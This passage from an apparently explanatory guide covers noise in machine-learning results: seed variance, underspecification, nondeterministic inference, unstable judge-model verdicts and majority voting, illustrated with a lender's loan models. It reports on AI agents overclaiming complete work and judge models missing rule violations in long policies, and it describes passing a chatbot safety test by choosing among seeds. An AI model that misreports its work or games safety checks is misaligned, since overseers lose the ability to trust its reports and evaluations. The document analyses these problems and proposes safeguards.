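| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Even the gap of 1.4 points looks worth exploiting, because less than one point separated the two best published methods for most of this benchmark's history. After 64 passes, the average network scored 94.42 per cent, while the luckiest seeds scored above 95 per cent and so made over a tenth fewer errors than average.

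Jordan tested whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks by dividing the test images into two halves and scoring every network on both. After 64 passes, the networks in the top quarter on the first half scored on average only 0.02 points above the mean on the second half. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. After short training, however, a seed that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

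### Why equally good models get different scores

Some test images are harder than others, but whether a fully trained network got one image wrong had almost no bearing on whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

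Let *e*ᵢ be the share of runs that get case *i* wrong, and *n* the number of test cases. If errors are independent, a test score behaves like the average of *n* tosses of differently weighted coins, and its variance is

(1/*n*²) Σ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ).

If a test has five cases, which 0, 10, 30, 50 and 100 per cent of runs get wrong, the terms *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ) are 0, 0.09, 0.21, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.55. Dividing by 25 gives a variance of 0.022, so scores have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points around an average of 62 per cent, even though no run is any better than another. With 5,000 cases in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.47 points. Cases that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the variance, so the chance variation comes entirely from contested cases like the lender's applicant.

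For the networks trained for 64 passes, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured figure was 0.149. For those trained for four passes, it predicts 0.22 points, far below the measured 0.56. Jordan proved that the excess reveals how much true accuracy varies. An unbiased estimate of the true variance is

(*n*/(*n* − 1)) × (variance of test scores − (1/*n*²) Σ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)).

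After 64 passes, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy across seeds is only 0.033 points. The variance in true accuracy is about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, so only about a twentieth of a seed's lead is likely to be real. A network that scores 95.0 per cent, 0.58 points above average, is probably about 0.03 points better than average on new images.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the lender can calculate the variance due to luck from the pairwise disagreement it has already measured. Two runs disagree about case *i* with probability 2*e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ), so the variance is *D*/(2*n*), where *D* is the average disagreement between two runs. If two of the lender's models disagree, on average, about 8 per cent of the 2,000 loans, the variance is 0.08/4,000 = 0.00002 and the standard deviation is 0.45 points. The best of ten equally good models would then score about 0.7 points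 above their average. If the lender's top model leads by that much, luck is enough to explain the lead, and that model's verdict on the applicant deserves no more weight than any of the other nine verdicts.

When the share of runs is calibrated, *D* equals the error rate, so a developer can predict the spread of scores from a single run. Jordan tested this on 511 yes-or-no tasks made by grouping the ten image classes, and the predictions were almost perfect (*R*² = 0.996). This method would overestimate the spread on data like the Taiwanese credit records, where the networks disagreed much less often than they erred.

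### Where some seeds really are better

Unstable training can produce real differences in accuracy between seeds. After four passes, the standard deviation of true accuracy in Jordan's experiment was 0.52 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of test scores. Instability can also be hard to see in the scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, the standard deviation of test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

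Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. With the smaller version, BERT-Base, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points in test scores but only 0.21 in true accuracy. The top 15 per cent of seeds on one set of examples were 0.09 points better than average on another. With BERT-Large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of a seed's lead in test score reflected a more accurate model. Earlier researchers had recommended fine-tuning BERT-Large many times and keeping the best result. Jordan's results support that advice for BERT-Large, but following it with BERT-Base would mostly have meant choosing lucky runs.

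A developer can detect some cases of real variation without examining individual errors. If errors are independent, changing the seed cannot move a score more than drawing a new test set of the same size would, because the average of *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ) is never larger than *ē*(1 − *ē*), where *ē* is the average error rate. The variation between fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* exceeded this limit, which suggests that some of those runs really were better at the task. A smaller spread can occur with or without real variation, so the developer then needs the full formula.

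### Equal scores that hide different behaviour

Everything so far assumes that the model will be used on cases like those in its test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied what happens when it isn't. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training population. Those models may rely on different patterns, but we can't distinguish them by their scores on that data.

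In an underspecified problem, several patterns fit the training data equally well, and the seed can determine which one a model uses. This differs from a more familiar fault, in which every model learns the same wrong pattern from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training pictures, so a model trained with any seed would tend to use it.

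D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two networks disagreed on 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on 51 per cent of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

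D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical models. They tested ten models for detecting eye disease that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was smaller, but that did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models were similarly calibrated on four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. The evidence was weaker for ten models that diagnosed skin conditions. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between seeds than overall accuracy did, but this seemed to be more than small-sample noise for only one type (*p* = 0.03), and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

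Jordan's method confirms that such differences can be real. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, a batch of 50 networks will typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. But the seeds that did well on sketches did no better than others on photographs of objects in unusual settings. A developer therefore can't look for a seed that is robust in general, and needs to compare seeds on examples of the particular change in images it expects.

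For the lender, that change might be a recession. Two of its models, one relying mainly on savings and the other mainly on job title, may predict repayment equally well in good years, but one may do worse than the other when employers start cutting jobs. Test scores from good years would not help the lender choose between them, but testing them on loans from an earlier recession might.

### Noise in language-model benchmarks

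If researchers run each language-model training method or design only once, an apparent gain of two points on a test could easily come from the seed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, they varied by 8 and 9 points. The variation was similarly large when Allen-Zhu fixed the order of the data and changed only the starting weights.

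These ranges come from fixed test sets, so they mix real differences with luck. On a test with 3,000 yes-or-no questions, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points, which would typically put the best and worst of eight runs about 2.6 points apart. Luck would typically produce a gap that large only if every answer were a coin toss, so part of the larger swings is probably real.

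Averages over many tests are much steadier than individual scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5, while the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. The method under study improved the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the seed, but its effect on the grammar score ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers repeated the last tenth of a training run on three separate sets of data. Some individual scores moved by more than a point, but the standard deviation of the average was only 0.1. That figure probably understates the full variation, because all three runs shared the first nine-tenths of training.

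A developer that can afford only one pretraining run can still find out which tests are noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Tests whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between the checkpoints of a single run, which are copies of the model saved during training (*R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). On one set of science questions, a single run's score ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score therefore risks mistaking noise for a better model, as choosing the best seed does.

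Readers of a figure for "seed variance" need to know what the seed controlled, because some of these figures involve no retraining. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds, but these were reruns of one finished model with random sampling turned off. Its developers warn against using the figures to compare models, because the reruns do not capture the chance involved in which questions are on the test. The nine models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the seed for sampling their answers changed. One of the maths tests had 30 questions, so a single answer was worth about 3 points.

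Because of this noise, a researcher who reports only the seeds that favour a new method can show an improvement that isn't real. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates this "seed hacking". In 1,000 simulations for each of several settings, a comparison based on standard deviations produced a false improvement 345 to 402 times. A paired *t*-test, which is stricter and compares results seed by seed, still produced one 141 to 191 times.

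Small improvements take many runs to confirm. Jordan (2024) reports in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* that if scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 points, confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs on average.

### Choosing a seed and confirming the choice

These results suggest a procedure for a developer that wants to choose among training runs:

1. **Check whether the runs really differ.** Compare the variance of their test scores with the variance that luck would produce. If there is no clear excess, deploy a run chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first one.
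2. **Look for a cause.** Large real differences are a sign of unstable training. Jordan cites work suggesting that longer fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate makes BERT-Large more stable, which may be better than searching for a good seed.
3. **Select on separate data.** The data should resemble the cases the model will meet in use, and the developer should not have used them for training. The developer should also decide beforehand how many runs to train and which score to use.
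4. **Confirm on fresh data.** Test the chosen model once on cases that played no part in the selection, and report that score. If the model disappoints, trying the runner-up on the same cases turns them into selection data too.

With ten runs, the first step will detect only large differences, because the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter. If chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.45 points, the lender could take an observed 1.5 as evidence of real differences between the runs, but not 0.5.

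The last step can require more data than the lender has. Suppose the chosen model and the one the lender would otherwise have deployed disagree about 8 per cent of applicants. In each of those cases one model is right and the other wrong, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.08/*n*). With 2,000 fresh loans that is 0.63 percentage points, too large to confirm a gain of half a point. The lender would need 12,800 loans for half a point to equal two standard errors.

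A seed that scores well on one task is also unlikely to help on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues, in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), examined a popular belief that the seed 42 gives better results. They found that none of their five seeds was consistently better across tasks.

With differentially private training, a developer should not select the seed at all. This method adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The seed determines the noise, so choosing it by a rule that an attacker could know or repeat makes the noise easier to guess and breaks the privacy guarantee.

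### Passing a fairness or safety test by choosing a seed

Developers can have a good reason to compare the fairness of models trained with different seeds. US discrimination law can make a lender liable if it refuses an equally effective policy that disadvantages a protected group less. Retraining with a different seed can produce an equally accurate model with different approval rates for men and women, so some scholars and regulators want firms to search for less discriminatory models.

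Fairness scores vary much more between runs than overall performance does. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced this to under-represented groups, for whom verdicts change most from run to run. In their experiments, the order of the training data mattered far more than the starting weights. When runs shared a data order but had different starting weights, their fairness scores rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. Independent errors would not produce this pattern, so the data order seems to have changed how the models treated the groups. Ganesh and colleagues could also set the gap between groups by designing the order for a single pass through the data, and they warn that a malicious developer could do the same.

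Even when models really differ in fairness, it can still be hard to select a fairer one. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) simulated a search through 100 random forests that differed only in the seed. They chose the forest with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, measured its gap on another, and repeated the search 2,000 times. On a US income dataset, the chosen forest's gap on the new data was 0.6 percentage points smaller than average, with no loss of accuracy. On the much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, the improvement disappeared. The chosen forest was the fairest of the 100 on the new data in only 0.4 per cent of searches, compared with about 1 per cent expected from picking at random.

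Laufer and colleagues conclude that even an honest search will sometimes discard a model that later turns out to be fairer, so it may be a mistake to punish a firm for rejecting one.

A lender also needs to know when it has searched enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a stopping rule that multiplies an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far by an upper limit on how much better it could be. With *t* models trained and an accepted risk *α* that the limit fails, the chance is at most

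1 − ((*t* − 1)/*α* + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)).

For 100 models and a risk of 5 per cent, this is 7.4 per cent. If the best model so far has a gap of 4 percentage points, the next one can at most close it, so the expected improvement is at most 0.074 × 4, or about 0.3 points. The lender can stop if that improvement is worth less to it than the cost of another training run. On credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the gain per additional model fell to hundredths of a per cent after about 60 models, and in several cases much sooner.

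The rule limits what further searching could achieve, but it does not show that the chosen model's true gap is 4 points. The lender selected that model because its measured gap was small, so its gap among future applicants is likely to be larger. Hays and colleagues allow for this by assuming the effect does not shrink as the search continues.

A safety test can have the same problem. Suppose a company may release a chatbot only if it gives fewer than 10 harmful answers to 500 test prompts. The company trains versions that differ only in their seed, and every version answers 450 of the prompts safely. The other 50 are difficult, and each version has a 30 per cent chance of learning to answer each one harmfully, independently of the others. Versions give 15 harmful answers on average, and only 4 per cent of them pass. But if the company trains 20 versions, there is a 56 per cent chance that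 at least one will pass. On 500 new prompts of the same kind, a version that passed would still give 15 harmful answers on average.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats a related practice as a form of *p*-hacking: trying different ways of grouping people until a fairness test gives the desired result. It recommends the usual corrections for multiple comparisons. In the chatbot example, the company could make the pass mark stricter with each additional version it tries, or test the chosen version on new prompts. An auditor can check either safeguard only if the company discloses how many versions it trained and discarded.

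## When a finished model contradicts itself on the same input

Suppose the lender's language model approves the applicant in the morning and refuses her in the afternoon, though nobody has changed the model, the instructions or her file. The cause is in how the software runs the finished model. A training seed can't explain the difference, because the weights were the same both times.

### Why a rerun can differ

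Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each word at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. If the model gives word *i* a score of *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the word's probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). If "approve" has a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "approve" to 0.84, and at zero the software always picks it. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the software draws each of those words too, and an early draw can change the rest of the argument.

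Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but most commercial services still give varying answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attribute this variation to changes in server load. They argued in September 2025 that the usual explanation, the unpredictable order in which a GPU adds numbers, is not the main cause when a finished model answers questions. That unpredictable order also makes training runs diverge.

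A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that each calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. The applicant's verdict could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Neither fixing the sampling seed nor switching from GPUs to ordinary processors would prevent this.

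A rounding difference can change the model's next word only when two words are almost equally likely. But a long chain of reasoning gives two runs many chances to diverge, and once one word differs, the model builds the rest of each answer on different text.

### What it costs to remove the variation

He and colleagues wrote batch-invariant kernels, which split each sum the same way for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 61.5 per cent less text in a given time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, built on these kernels and cut the loss to about 34 per cent.

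Making one person's answers repeatable can also slow responses for people who don't need repeatability. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request for deterministic output to ten ordinary requests cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, checking it with repeatable arithmetic and redoing any part that differs, so that the slowdown depends on how many requests need deterministic output. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could take up to 36 times as long as the standard kind. Its alternative relies on most standard kernels giving a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape.

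A lender that runs its own model could accept the drawbacks of deterministic software for loan decisions alone. One that buys access to somebody else's model usually can't make that choice and has to measure the variation instead. Deterministic software would give a borderline applicant the same answer every time, but the verdict would be no better founded, because a tiny rounding effect might still have decided it.

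### How often judge models change their verdicts

Much of the evidence on reruns comes from judge models, language models that grade other models' answers, often by choosing the better of two. Researchers can send a judge the same saved answers repeatedly, so any change in the verdict comes from the judge.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly on the same inputs at temperature zero. In a pilot, the model judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each. The flip rate for each pair of answers was the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, which is the pairwise disagreement measure applied to reruns. Ten of the 50 cases were not unanimous, and in those cases 32.2 per cent of pairs of runs disagreed, so the flip rate across all 50 was 6.4 per cent. A larger test with 5,000 comparisons gave a flip rate of 4.9 per cent, with 12.5 per cent of cases not unanimous.

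Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two smaller OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 tasks and defined the flip rate as the share of runs that differed from the majority verdict. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and counted the prompts whose outcome changed between a win, a tie and a loss. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine more recent models on tasks such as spotting unsafe or toxic text. Its rate is an average across identical reruns, reruns with a meaningless string added to the instructions, and reruns with two opposing arguments in reverse order.

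| Study | Judge | Temperature | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari, pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 6.4% |
| Ayyagari, full test | Four models | 0 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 0.13–9.7% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | Runs outside the majority | 13.6% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 | 0 | Prompts whose win, tie or loss changes | 21.2% |
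| *Jagged Judges* | Nine models | 0 where possible | Verdicts that differ from the first | 2–9% |

The formulas alone account for some of the differences. If ten runs of a case split eight to two, Yagubyan's formula gives 20 per cent and Ayyagari's gives 36 per cent. Yagubyan's average of 13.6 per cent would be between 14 and 25 per cent on Ayyagari's formula, depending on how the flips are spread over the tasks.

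Lowering the temperature to zero cut Yagubyan's flip rates from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so any preference for the answer shown first would add to the flips.

Yorke's rate is high in large part because of the cases chosen. The two models being compared were almost evenly matched, so close calls were common. When an earlier run had scored a prompt as an exact tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for prompts with a clear winner. Each outcome also combined two judgements, one for each order of the answers, and a change in either could change the outcome. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0 per cent of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

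The instructions also had a large effect. When Yorke told the judge to give only a label, without reasoning first, the rate fell to between 2.0 and 7.0 per cent, depending on the rest of the instructions. The lower rate did not show that the verdicts were better, because with the standard criteria the label-only judge called ties on 43.5 per cent of prompts, up from 18.5 per cent.

Even on the same cases and the same cloud platform, Ayyagari's four judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2 per cent there and 9.7 per cent on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Part of the gap may come from the platform, because Ayyagari did not stop it from returning saved answers. If it returned them more often for Haiku, that model would look steadier than it is.

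These rates also shouldn't be applied to judges with more factual tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a judge an AI agent's final report and a list of the files the agent opened. The judge had to decide whether the report admitted any gaps, left them out or falsely claimed a complete review. A judge would probably contradict itself less often on that question than on which of two good essays is better.

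### Why rankings can hold when verdicts do not

Yorke's judge changed a fifth of its outcomes, but the overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100 over three runs. Between the first two runs, outcomes shifted towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49, so most of the changes cancelled out.

By the variance formula for test scores, if two runs disagree on a share *D* of *n* yes-or-no verdicts, the overall score has a standard deviation of √(*D*/(2*n*)) across reruns. For Ayyagari's main judge on Arena-Hard, with *D* = 0.049 and 500 prompts per model, that is about 0.7 percentage points. Noise of that size won't reorder models that are ten points apart. In ten reruns with this judge, the top model and the sets of models in the top three and top five never changed.

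The order of models with similar scores is less stable. On AlpacaEval, two Llama models had win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 per cent, and they swapped places in four of the ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less consistent judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed between the two runs in at least half of all pairs. Yorke's candidate model came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in three identical runs.

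For rankings, though, the choice of prompts matters more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari found that six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were statistically indistinguishable, and that a perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved. Someone who wants a more precise ranking should therefore add prompts before rerunning the judge on the existing ones. Reruns are more useful when each verdict has its own consequence, as when a judge flags replies for safety review or labels training examples.

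### Moral verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the stability of moral verdicts on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or there was too little information. Each model judged every original dilemma three times at a temperature of 0.4, so some of the variation came from sampling.

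The researchers then had another model rewrite the dilemmas while keeping the conflict the same. Some rewrites made a trivial edit, such as changing the weather. Others changed the point of view, for instance by telling the story in the third person, and dropped the forum's own vocabulary. The results were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after a change in point of view |
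|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits do little more than ordinary reruns, since their average flip rate of 7.5 per cent is within the range of the first column. But the columns use different formulas. The first asks whether *any* of three runs differed, while the others compare one new verdict with the most common of the three. When a case splits between two verdicts, chance alone would make a single new verdict differ only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. For GPT-4.1, that is 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, well below the 7.3 per cent observed after trivial edits. Chance could explain DeepSeek's result, but for GPT-4.1 the edits themselves probably changed some verdicts.

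The dilemmas on which a model contradicted itself were also the ones where rewriting was most likely to change its verdict. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 dilemmas 15 times each. They measured the spread of verdicts over 14 of the runs by normalised entropy,

NE = −(1/log 5) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. It is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. They kept the remaining run apart and counted how often rewriting changed its verdict. The correlation between spread and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. When the entropy was about 0.05, which means almost complete agreement, the predicted flip rate was 15 to 25 per cent. At 0.4, roughly a 65–35 split between two verdicts, it was 35 to 55 per cent.

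Rerunning a model a few times therefore takes little compute and can identify moral questions on which its answer is fragile. It won't find all of them, because verdicts on even the steadiest dilemmas flipped fairly often after the dilemmas were rewritten. *Jagged Judges* reports that, among predictors that take little compute, the best predictor of an unstable verdict was how strongly a panel of judge models agreed at the start.

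### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can also be inconsistent on questions with an obvious right answer. Google DeepMind released a test of this, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the test has 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic abilities, and checks whether a model can solve a task and slight variations of it every time. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

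Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with every attempt correct on 92.4 per cent of the question families. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3 and 100 per cent. The models could evidently solve nearly all the tasks, but not reliably. Small failure rates add up quickly when every attempt must be correct. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get ten attempts in a row right only 90 per cent of the time.

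### Repeating and voting

A deployer can reduce the effect of random variation by asking the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6 per cent of the time. On average, reaching 90 per cent agreement took three runs, and reaching 95 per cent took 11. For tasks with a flip rate of 10 per cent or more, reaching 90 per cent took 15 runs, and on the hardest of these tasks even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95 per cent.

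Voting takes more runs to identify a judge's preference when that preference is weak. If a judge picks answer A in 70 per cent of runs, a majority of 11 independent runs will favour A 92 per cent of the time. If it picks A in 55 per cent of runs, the figure is only 63 per cent. Forcing a winner here would turn a very weak preference into a firm verdict, so the procedure needs a rule for recording a tie.

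Suppose the lender has two draft letters explaining each refusal and uses a judge model to choose the clearer one. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the model version, instructions, temperature and any limit on reasoning. Turn off caching, because a saved answer is not a new run.
2. **Choose the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand.** With 20 runs, the lender might require at least 15 votes for a winner. A judge with no preference would produce such a result by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The equivalent pass mark is 9 for ten runs and 33 for 50.
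3. **Show each draft first in half of the runs.** Record which draft won, not just whether the winner came first or second.
4. **Count the votes.** If the judge itself calls a tie, give half a vote to each draft.
5. **Record a tie if neither draft reaches the pass mark.** Keep the vote count with the verdict.

Three pairs of letters might come out like this:

| Pair | Votes for A when shown first | Votes for A when shown second | Total for A | Record |
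|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17 of 20 | A is clearer |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 20 | Tie |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 11 of 20 | Tie, with strong position bias |

A tie means only that the judge did not separate the drafts in 20 runs. If the judge favours A in 70 per cent of runs on average, A will get the 15 votes it needs only about 42 per cent of the time. With 50 runs and a pass mark of 33, A would win nearly four times in five. The lender can save money by using 50 runs only for pairs where the difference matters, but it should choose those pairs in advance. If it kept adding runs until one draft passed, it would declare too many winners.

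### What voting cannot repair

In the third pair, the judge nearly always chose whichever draft it saw first. If the lender had shown A first every time, A would probably have won by about 20 votes to none. Like a seed, the order of the drafts has nothing to do with their clarity, but its effect always runs in the same direction, so more votes make the wrong verdict look more certain. Finding a systematic error like this requires varying the suspected cause on purpose.

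Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks (*p* = 0.024). However, GPT-4o-mini had written one of the two answers in each pair, and Yagubyan accepts that a preference for its own writing, rather than position bias, could explain part of the result. When Ayyagari swapped the order of two answers in a pilot, the stronger model won both times, but a small bias would be easier to see in a close contest.

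A judge can give consistent verdicts on reruns and still depend heavily on its instructions. To separate this effect from rerun noise, Yorke took the share of outcomes that differed between two sets of instructions and subtracted the average share that changed when each set was rerun. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9 per cent of outcomes. Reruns of the two versions changed 21.2 and 19.3 per cent, an average of 20.25, so the excess was about 6.7 percentage points. Asking for only a label produced an excess of 28.2 points, even though the label-only judge's outcomes changed less often on reruns than those of the judge it was compared with.

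Changing the judge can reveal errors that rerunning one model would miss. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently confirmed 12 of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models, but four of the 12 did not hold up once the Claude judges were added. In one comparison, Gemini was the only judge to rank itself above a rival. It may have favoured its own answers, but some answers in this test had been cut short, and judges may have treated those differently.

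Judge models can also become more lenient when they have more rules to check. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judge models whether an AI system's reply broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a larger set containing it. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The reply called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, but did not encourage the parent to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once.

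A reply that breaks one rule in a set can't comply with the whole set. Liao and colleagues found that the contradictions were almost always in the lenient direction and that, in every model they tested, contradictions became more common as the set grew. If the lender used such a judge to check its chatbot against a long policy, 20 runs might all miss the same violation.

Checking the rules one at a time would avoid this leniency, but it costs more and can raise false alarms. If a judge had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each of 57 rules, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 44 per cent of harmless replies. The lender could compare both methods with a person's verdicts on a sample of replies. Liao and colleagues found that training the judge further and making the rules clearer made it more consistent, but asking it to reason in a structured way did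 not reliably help.

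## Deciding a case on which equally good models disagree

The lender still has to decide about the applicant its ten models split on, seven to three. It can keep one model and accept its verdict, combine all ten, pass her file to a person, ask her for more information, or use the disagreement to correct the models.

### Keeping one model

A single model costs the least to train and run, and it is about as accurate as any of the other nine. It also gives two applicants with identical files the same verdict, provided the software is deterministic. The drawback is that a different seed could have reversed the verdicts on contested applicants. That may be acceptable when little is at stake, such as when choosing which leaflet to send. Here too the lender needs to fix a rule in advance for choosing the model, because an employee who saw all ten verdicts first would in effect be deciding the case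 personally.

In medicine, the share of contested cases can vary widely. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. Their main experiment used 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of image type and network design. Within each combination, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Networks of one design gave conflicting verdicts on 1.2 per cent of blood-cell images, while networks of another did so on half of the breast ultrasound images, for which there were only 546 training examples.

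A hospital that picked the top-scoring network would have had little reason to trust its diagnosis over another network's. By the study's main test, only two of the 1,000 networks were clearly less accurate than the best in their group. A more sensitive test, which compares errors image by image, distinguished many more from the best, but several networks in every group were still indistinguishable.

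A better model can reduce conflict without the expense of using several. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger version of one design, accuracy on breast ultrasound rose from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of images with unanimous verdicts rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate, and the share of unanimous verdicts hardly changed.

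### Voting or averaging

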